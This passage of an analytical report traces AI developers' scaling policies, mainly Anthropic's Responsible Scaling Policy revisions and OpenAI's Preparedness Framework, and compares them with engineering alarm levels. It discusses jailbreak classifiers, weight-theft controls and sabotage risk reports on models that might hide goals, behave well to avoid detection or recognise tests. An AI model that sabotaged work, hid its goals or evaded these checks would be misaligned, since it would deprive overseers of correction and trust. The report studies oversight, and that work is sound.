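That is a reasonable argument, since a hurried test can miss an ability that a later, better one would find. But the company's own figures suggest that the longer interval could let a model exceed the sixfold buffer between tests. It informally estimated that improvements made after the main training run were worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year, or about 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six. Multiplying these by a fourfold increase in training gives a maximum gain between tests of about 5.3-fold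 under the old three-month rule and 6.9-fold under the new six-month rule.

Anthropic loosened its schedule while its models were, by its own assessment, still below the threshold, whereas the engineers at Nicoll Highway relaxed their alarm level after the wall's movement had exceeded it.

### Thresholds and safeguards in version 2

From version 2.0 on, each safety level was a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when it applied. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had four thresholds. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

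| Threshold | Ability | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 security and deployment standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 expected; details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own are acceptable |
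| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress, to about two years' worth in one | At least ASL-4 security |

A model's ability to operate and replicate on its own became a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, rather than a trigger for safeguards. Anthropic had come to believe that its original threshold for this ability did not call for ASL-3.

Version 2 also changed the burden of proof. Anthropic now had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, and if it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. The case had to include an analysis of likely threats, test results, a forecast, and evidence that skilled people could not draw the ability out of a version of the model that had no safety training. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Before release, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term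 Benefit Trust, an outside body the company had set up to hold it accountable. Under such a rule, the designers at Mount Polley would have had to treat the clay as weak until drilling showed that it was strong.

If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the company could use quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If it could not do that, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, and it would not train an equally capable model until the security standard was in place.

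A footnote, similar to METR's escape clause, said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. In the stricter 2023 version, Anthropic foresaw loosening its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, and said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous too.

### Claude Opus 4: acting without proof

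Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had stayed below the CBRN-3 threshold but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to prepare the safeguards for its next top model, whether or not the tests showed a need. It wanted them ready early and expected to need practice running them.

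In the system card, which reports test results for the new models, Anthropic describes a trial that measured how much Claude helped people plan a biological attack. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude averaged 25 per cent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

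On its face the model passed. But the groups were small, and each average carried a margin of 13 points either way. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Level of concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% points to it | 83% |
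| Second long virology task | The same | 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Beats experts on at least 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as the previous model already was |

Deloitte's staff also questioned the model for three days. They found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every plan in the trial also contained critical failures.

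Anthropic said that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and that models take longer to assess as they get closer to it. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, explained the decision to TIME's Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it was unsure whether a model could help a novice terrorist. The company might go back to ASL-2 if further testing showed the safeguards to be unnecessary. This is progressive modification, as at the Singapore and Crossrail excavations.

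The company had more discretion than the rule suggests. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored 55 and 64 per cent on the virology tasks, both in the middle zone where the company's scheme requires additional evaluation. Anthropic kept this model at ASL-2, citing only a 1.70-fold improvement in the planning trial and Deloitte's finding that the model was clearly weaker than Opus 4. But the trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4.

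It is also uncertain how much such tests reveal about real attacks. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg asked exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. The company acknowledged that it did not know how a better plan on paper translates into real-world success, or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters.

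### The safeguards that were ready

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. They targeted "universal" jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions, because making a weapon takes many steps and an attacker would need help repeatedly. Slower monitoring systems looked for anything the classifiers had missed, and the company paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. Perrigo reports that by the launch these outsiders had found one universal jailbreak, which the company fixed, and that the finder received $25,000.

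Anthropic expected to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks of learning about a new jailbreak. An attacker would need the model's help over a long period, so this could well be quick enough, provided that monitoring detects the jailbreak.

Anthropic cannot recover stolen weights, so its security has to stop a theft before it is complete. The company had added more than 100 controls, including a requirement that a second person approve any access to the weights. It had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. If, for example, the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and at most 10 gigabytes could leave each hour, a theft would take 100 hours, and defenders would have that long to notice it. In 2025 these limits were still preliminary, and Anthropic expected to make them strict enough "over time". It was also working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to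 its controls.

### The change of 14 May

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

The company called this a minor revision and explained it in the changelog. It argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. It also argued that the main danger at AI R&D-4 is a model sabotaging work inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

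The argument about novices and weapons has some force, although a stolen model could spread widely. The argument about AI research is weaker, since a reckless rival would gain a great deal by stealing a model that could do a researcher's work. The new scope is also awkward in practice because criminal gangs, which remained within the standard, commonly break into companies by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic did not say how many employees the exclusion covered.

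Anthropic changed its security standard days before applying it. In Peck's terms, it left the trigger where it was and reduced the contingency measure. The published documents do not show whether the company's security already met the old standard. If it did, the company had little need for the change. If it did not, the company may have been in breach of its policy from the moment it could not rule out CBRN-3, unless it was using interim measures.

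### Ruling out an automated researcher

The tests for the AI R&D-4 threshold became too easy. In May 2025, Anthropic was still using standard programming tasks to show that its models were well short of the threshold. In one task, designed by METR, the model had to find near-duplicate lines in a large file. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, above the limit of 20 per cent, so the company stopped relying on that test to rule out the threshold capability. On a set of 42 harder programming problems, the model solved an average of 16.6, still fewer than half. All the Anthropic researchers surveyed agreed that Opus 4 could not do the work of an entry-level colleague.

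By February 2026 Anthropic had little evidence left for ruling out the threshold except a survey of its staff. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes the company's statement that Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated" most of its automated evaluations, so they no longer gave useful evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The employees knew the work better than anyone outside, but there were few of them, their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, and they worked for the company whose obligations depended on the answer.

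Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought the company was right to release the model under ASL-3. He also thought its system for deciding such questions had broken down, though he considered every other developer's system worse.

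### Sabotage risk reports

Anthropic had prepared for this difficulty when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded it. Each report would meet the AI R&D-4 requirement for a written case, so the company would not have to rely on a doubtful judgement about whether a model had crossed the threshold. Because Anthropic already applied ASL-3 security, it was now doing in substance what the threshold required.

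Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 deals with the danger that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by distorting the results of safety research. The company was already using Opus 4.6 heavily for its own coding and research, sometimes without a human operator. The case has four parts:

1. The company's training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals. Earlier models, in wide use, had shown no warning signs of this.
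2. Simulated scenarios, monitoring and examinations of the model's internal workings found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from these tests.
4. It is not good enough at long-term planning, or at reasoning out of sight, to do ambitious harm while monitoring is in place.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". The first part of the argument resembles the reasoning at Mount Polley, where each raise that held seemed to confirm the design. Anthropic acknowledged that this part works only for a model much like its predecessor, and that a model might in principle behave well for months to avoid being caught. The third part is meant to address that possibility, and will be harder to defend as models become more capable.

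Anthropic published the report on 10 February 2026, a few days after it released the model and after its own staff had begun using it, which is not the timing Peck would have advised. The same approach would not be enough for AI R&D-5, which requires security against hostile states. In May 2025, according to Perrigo, Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to such attackers.

### Criticism and the company's replies

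The best-documented complaint is that Anthropic left the higher levels undefined. In 2023 it had promised to define the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the day Opus 4 came out, pointed out that the company had not done so. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later that the current one contained thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs.

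Both sides were partly right. The company had formally dropped the promise in March 2025, explaining in its changelog that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. It did test Opus 4 against the higher thresholds, but one of the three biological tests it used had no clear passing score. The company had still not written the ASL-4 safeguards, so for the next threshold it had a trigger level and some means of measuring, but no prepared response.

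In response to the broader complaint that a company can revise its promises whenever it likes, the spokesperson said that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process makes hasty changes less likely, but the decision remains within the company. Perrigo noted that Anthropic alone judged whether it was complying and faced no outside penalty if it was not.

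The policy also never quantified the "acceptable levels" it aimed to keep risks below, either as a probability or as an expected number of deaths. The closest figure was the limit of 2.8 times in the planning trial, which came from a threat analysis that the company did not publish. In version 2.2, the company admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for weapons. It kept a list of abilities that would concern it, and treated the list as sensitive because publishing it might help attackers.

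That secrecy is defensible, but it makes the thresholds hard for outsiders to verify. To address this, Anthropic shared its full biological assessment with its outside testing partners and promised a yearly third-party review. The review would check whether the company had followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions about a model were correct. AI R&D-4 is hard to verify even though its wording is public, because an outsider would have to know what work an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does.

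## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite: the pause commitment withdrawn

Anthropic replaced its scaling policy on 24 February 2026, two weeks after it published the sabotage report for Opus 4.6. In version 3.0, it withdrew its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It listed the precautions it would take regardless of what other companies did, and separately described the stronger ones it thought the whole industry needed.

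### What the rewrite removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) does not include this commitment. It also stops setting safety levels for future models, because Anthropic had come to think that fixed lists of controls were too rigid. Under the new version, a developer should instead make a strong argument at each threshold that the danger is contained.

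| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Apply equally strong protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers |
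| High-stakes sabotage by a model | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe likelier |
| Automated research | Security research, full logging of critical development work, alignment assessments and better internal testing | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

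Of the right-hand column, Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund stress that the rewrite lowered none of the existing safeguards. It did weaken the promise of stronger ones later. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically sped up AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security. Williams and Freund equate this with the research organisation RAND's security level 4, which is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. In version 3.0, that level is only a recommendation.

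The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", but it promises to report whether it meets them. It will also try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. The report must estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify continuing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If the case for continuing relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

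Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer then receives a nearly complete text and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

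An appendix still obliges Anthropic to delay development and release in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

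If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to copy, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

The appendix imposes no delay when several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The two duties to delay also require good evidence about competitors, which the company expects it will often lack. Without that evidence, neither duty applies, whereas Version 2 had put the burden of proof on Anthropic.

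Williams and Freund see the policy's starting point as having moved from strong safeguards to weaker ones. Under the old policy, the company could lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### The company's three reasons

Anthropic explained that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. It had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, models came close to thresholds, and the tests could not show whether they had crossed them.

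Anthropic's main example was biology. By early 2026 its models passed most of its quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because knowing biology is different from making a weapon. Anthropic therefore supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory. Those results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

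If a trial lasts longer than the gap between models, its results apply only to a model that the company has already surpassed. The engineers at the Moorgate shaft also had ambiguous readings, but the excavation went no deeper during their two-week review. Anthropic continued development during its trial, so the trial became out of date.

In 2025 Anthropic could apply the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that they were needed, because the safeguards were ready. It had none ready for the next level, so the same caution could have meant pausing on inconclusive evidence.

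Anthropic's other two reasons concern what a single company can do. Anthropic wrote that governments had moved slowly and that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also argued that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without collective action, citing RAND's judgement that security level 5, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible".

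That quotation supports the argument less than it appears to. The next security requirement in the old policy corresponded to RAND's level 4, which Anthropic did not say was impossible. Still, reaching it might have required a long pause, during which rivals could have moved ahead.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real. They conclude that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should press for stronger regulation than it has, though they acknowledge that the political climate makes this hard.

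### Was a commitment broken?

Holden Karnofsky, who had popularised the term "if-then commitments" in 2024, led the work on version 3.0. According to Williams and Freund's summary of his defence of it, he acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from implied promises to pause as needed to keep risks low. He thought sufficient regulation was unlikely and emphasised how much effort even the ASL-3 protections had taken.

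Williams and Freund also report a justification based on incentives. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. The contractor at Heathrow had a similar reason not to find fault with its own tunnel. If less depends on the assessment, the company can be more candid about it, but the assessment also provides less protection. After Heathrow, the parties instead changed who interpreted the readings and who paid for stopping.

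Critics complained that Anthropic had made the commitment look more binding than it was, or had abandoned it once keeping it became inconvenient. The policy texts support part of this criticism.

The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version had one for extreme emergencies, and the later footnote about competitors was broader. Anthropic had also reserved the right to revise the policy, and it published the new text on the day it took effect, so the change broke none of its own rules.

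Anthropic did not rely on the footnote either. It removed the commitment in anticipation of a world in which one developer pauses while careless ones carry on. Version 3.0 describes this world but states that "this situation has not yet arisen".

It is less clear whether the commitment had begun to constrain Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic held that Opus 4.6 had not crossed even the lower of its two research thresholds, and the company was already meeting most of that threshold's requirements. On 10 November, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold that replaced the higher one. The old and new thresholds are defined differently, but if version 2.2 had still applied, Anthropic would probably have had to show that it had ASL-4 security, pause, or invoke the footnote that might have excused it from pausing.

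A commitment can be open to revision and still be serious if someone else has to agree to the change. In Singapore, a contractor cannot relax an approved alarm level without going back to the building authority. Anthropic's board had to consult the Trust, but nobody outside the company's structure could refuse the change.

Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They blame Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding, but conclude that openly dropping a commitment is better than leaving in place one it would not honour. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs without offering Risk Reports or roadmaps in return.

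### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the linked version on 12 November. There is no sign that a later version had replaced it by early December.

| Threshold | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons | Looser in scope, otherwise much the same |
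| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Version 3.0 replaced help for a state programme with help for expert-backed teams, but required damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Stricter about who counts, looser about the damage |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Version 3.3 required the model to stand in for a scarce specialist, and lowered the damage to the level of COVID-19 | Clearer; looser about ability, stricter about damage |
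| Work of an entry-level researcher | Version 3.0 removed it | Looser |
| High-stakes sabotage | Version 3.0 added it; Anthropic later renamed it without changing the definition | Stricter, since it is new |
| Automated research | Version 3.1 specified that AI progress must double, not researchers' productivity | Clearer, in the looser direction |
| Automated research | Version 3.4 excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown | Clearer and looser |

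The revised threshold for novel weapons is the most concrete of these. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model to design and deploy a weapon that, with nothing better than the AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The fixed baseline matters because, if each new model were compared with the previous year's, it might add only a little and never cross the threshold. But a model that helps specialists a great deal without replacing them no longer meets it.

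Anthropic had to revise the automated-research threshold twice. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would be easier to achieve.

Anthropic illustrates the difference with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic improvement, efficiency grows ninefold, but computing power still grows threefold. The total gain is then 27-fold, or one and a half years' progress, so the threshold is not met.

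Under version 3.4, the threshold can be crossed in two ways. The first is for models to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. For the second, automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

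The July revision explicitly excluded one case. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools but stays constant with them. AI has then doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it is looking for the start of runaway self-improvement. The reasoning is coherent, but it depends on how fast research would have gone without AI, which is another quantity that nobody can measure directly. The words "or expect", however, let the company act on a forecast before the acceleration appears in its results.

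Some changes did not concern thresholds. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic might pause even when the appendix did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read the complete Risk Report, but Version 3.4 let the company restrict access as long as at least 200 employees could still read it. The policy relies on those employees to object if the public version leaves out too much.

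### What the reviewers found

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0. On 8 May METR (2026) released a review of the section on automated research. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through automated research was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It said that the staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

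The 186-page second report came out on 14 August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a personal website, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests no longer gave useful evidence.

Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, and revised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 requires each Risk Report to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards Anthropic has claimed, and the company did make this one public. The gap shows that a safeguard activated on time may still not work as intended.

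Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight claims, up from four in the February sabotage report. The limitations it discusses include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that the company repeatedly concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions, and finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the core risks. He also notes that the Trust had not used its new power to request an external review.

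Outside reviews happened anyway, on varying terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic did not veto publication or redact anything, but it had the right to veto, which the policy's standard for a full external review does not give it.

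METR had much more access for two documents it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In Anthropic's illustration, a factor of two would mean an 81-fold gain in a year, and 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain. No estimate of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two with confidence. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

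Anthropic had revised this threshold on 8 July, one week before the date the report covers. The revision is uncomfortably similar to what happened at Nicoll Highway, where the people whose work depended on an alarm level also changed it while the readings were high. Unlike those engineers, Anthropic published each change with a reason and let an outside body check the figures.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up its competitors. AP (2026) reported the headline result, that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

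### The threshold met by forecast

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about a trend. He found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

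Zinner also compared successive drafts of the filing. In October the company warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards. In November it added that this had already happened. Most of the available evidence lags behind the research that produced it, so acting on a forecast is a sensible way to gain time to respond. But the company has not said which models it expects to cause the acceleration, or when.

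The declaration weakly supports the argument about incentives. Anthropic announced a threshold crossing when the crossing did not trigger an automatic pause, but a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things.

Part of the planned response was ready. Anthropic had launched its security research projects by April. It had also promised an automated system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met that goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounty programmes that ran from April to September. The security projects are attempts to find stronger security, so Anthropic can complete its plan and still lack protection against state-backed thieves.

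The policy is also unclear about how much else the declaration triggers. External review is compulsory for reports on a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold only because of a forecast about its overall pace, it may not yet have such a model. Anthropic states in the filing that it is still "evaluating the implications". In its roadmap of 19 October, it promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

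On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the decision from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by chief executive Dario Amodei. Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

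Nine months after withdrawing its commitment to pause, the company had voluntarily paused at least the public release of models. Halting public release does not by itself restrict how the company's own researchers use an unreleased model, and automated research takes place inside the company. Version 3.4 allows such a pause but does not specify which safeguards must be in place before it ends.

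## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have their own scaling policy. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a model it was still developing had crossed a threshold at which its policy calls for a halt. It stopped some of the work and released the model about four weeks later. Google DeepMind's policy sets a warning threshold below each critical level, and at least one Gemini model has reached one.

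### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published the current version of its framework, the second, in April 2025. There is no sign that a later one had replaced it by early December 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and if tests can measure it. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three abilities qualify, each with two thresholds:

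| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps a novice with basic technical training make a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a weapon without human help |
| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws by itself | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a general goal |
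| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

A model rated High needs strong security while OpenAI develops it. If the rating is for weapons or cyberattacks, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before release. Before using a model rated High for cyberattacks widely inside the company, OpenAI must also protect against the model acting on its own.

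A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not specified those safeguards, so at all three Critical thresholds its framework required it to "halt further development" until it had. In Peck's terms, OpenAI had set a trigger level, but its only prepared contingency measure was to stop work.

One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement would detect it late. The test is met when models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustain that pace for several months. If that means three months, the test would be met about three generations after the acceleration began. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a research agent that outperforms human scientists.

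### Tests and decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI tests each frontier model before release, and again after an unexpectedly large improvement or a significant change in how people can use the model. It does not retest at fixed intervals. It also tests agents for internal use if they substantially advance the frontier. It runs automated tests first, with passing marks set in advance, and experts investigate further if the results are unclear. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests.

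Because people may later find ways to get better performance from a model, OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on the model's ability, whereas Painter wanted an upper bound.

Linking tests to releases fits the High level better than the Critical one. A Critical model is supposed to have extra safeguards while it is still in training, but OpenAI commits to testing during training only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. If the forecasts underestimate the risk, the model could pass the threshold well before anyone tests it.

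The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee decides, and may do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision. Nobody outside the company has to agree, whereas at the Moorgate shaft the independent checker had to.

Accounts also differed in 2026 on whether the team behind the process still existed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported the team disbanded in July, but OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

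*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, welcomed the framework's attention to models acting against their developer's wishes inside the company. But it found that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The critique also expressed moderate concern about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones.

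### The clause on competitors

If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of ability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

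The reasoning is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from an unguarded model, guarding a second one prevents less harm. The last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but the minimum it sets is only just above the safeguards of the least careful developer, and any number of companies could use a similar clause to lower their safeguards to that level. The reasoning also applies better to misuse than to a model that acts on its own, since a rival's carelessness does not make it safer for OpenAI to lose control of its own model.

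Anthropic's 2026 appendix works in the opposite direction, since it can require the company to delay until its precautions match those of careful competitors. OpenAI did not invoke its clause when it announced the release described next.

### Astra: the first Critical model

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing. OpenAI therefore had about six months between the two levels, but did not publish the missing Critical standards in that time.

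On 1 September the company confirmed the finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives this evidence:

- Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.
- Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
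- In trials led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that could take effect when the browser opened a web file. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but these examples cover few. OpenAI either interpreted the threshold cautiously or had evidence it did not publish.

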